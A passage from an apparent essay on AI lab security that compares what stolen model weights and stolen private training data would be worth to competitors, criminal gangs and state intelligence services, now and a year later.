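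Suppose a competitor steals private data that cost its owner $1 billion, the amount Anthropic's leaders reportedly discussed for simulated environments. The competitor can't use all of it, because some of it duplicates what it already has or depends on software it didn't steal. If half is useful and the competitor would otherwise have bought it, the competitor saves $500 million. Suppose also that a year later, half of the useful data has become too easy for current models.

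| What the thief takes | Worth to the competitor now | Worth to someone who gets the same files a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | About $190 million | Close to zero |
| Private data | $500 million | $250 million |

Today's ranking depends on the one percent share and both halves, which are all assumptions. The weights could be worth more than the data now if they won the competitor at least 2.7 percent of Anthropic's sales instead of one percent, or if the competitor could use less than 19 percent of the data, and both are possible. The ranking after a year depends much less on these assumptions. If companies kept publishing strong models, free models would by then have been as good as the stolen one for roughly six to eight months, so the data would be worth more even if only a small part of it were still useful.

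A criminal gang that can't train models has no direct use for a billion dollars' worth of training exercises and would have to find a buyer. Hackers asked only $25,000 for Mistral's source code, which suggests that buyers may be hard to find. The gang might prefer the weights, or better still personal records that it could use for extortion.

An intelligence service that wanted to break into foreign networks this year would very likely take the weights, because it could use the model immediately and in secret. The four to seven months before a free model caught up might be all the time it needed. A state that wanted to build up its own AI industry over the next decade would have more reason to take the data. It would perhaps have even more reason to take the algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, which would help it make better use of any data it had.
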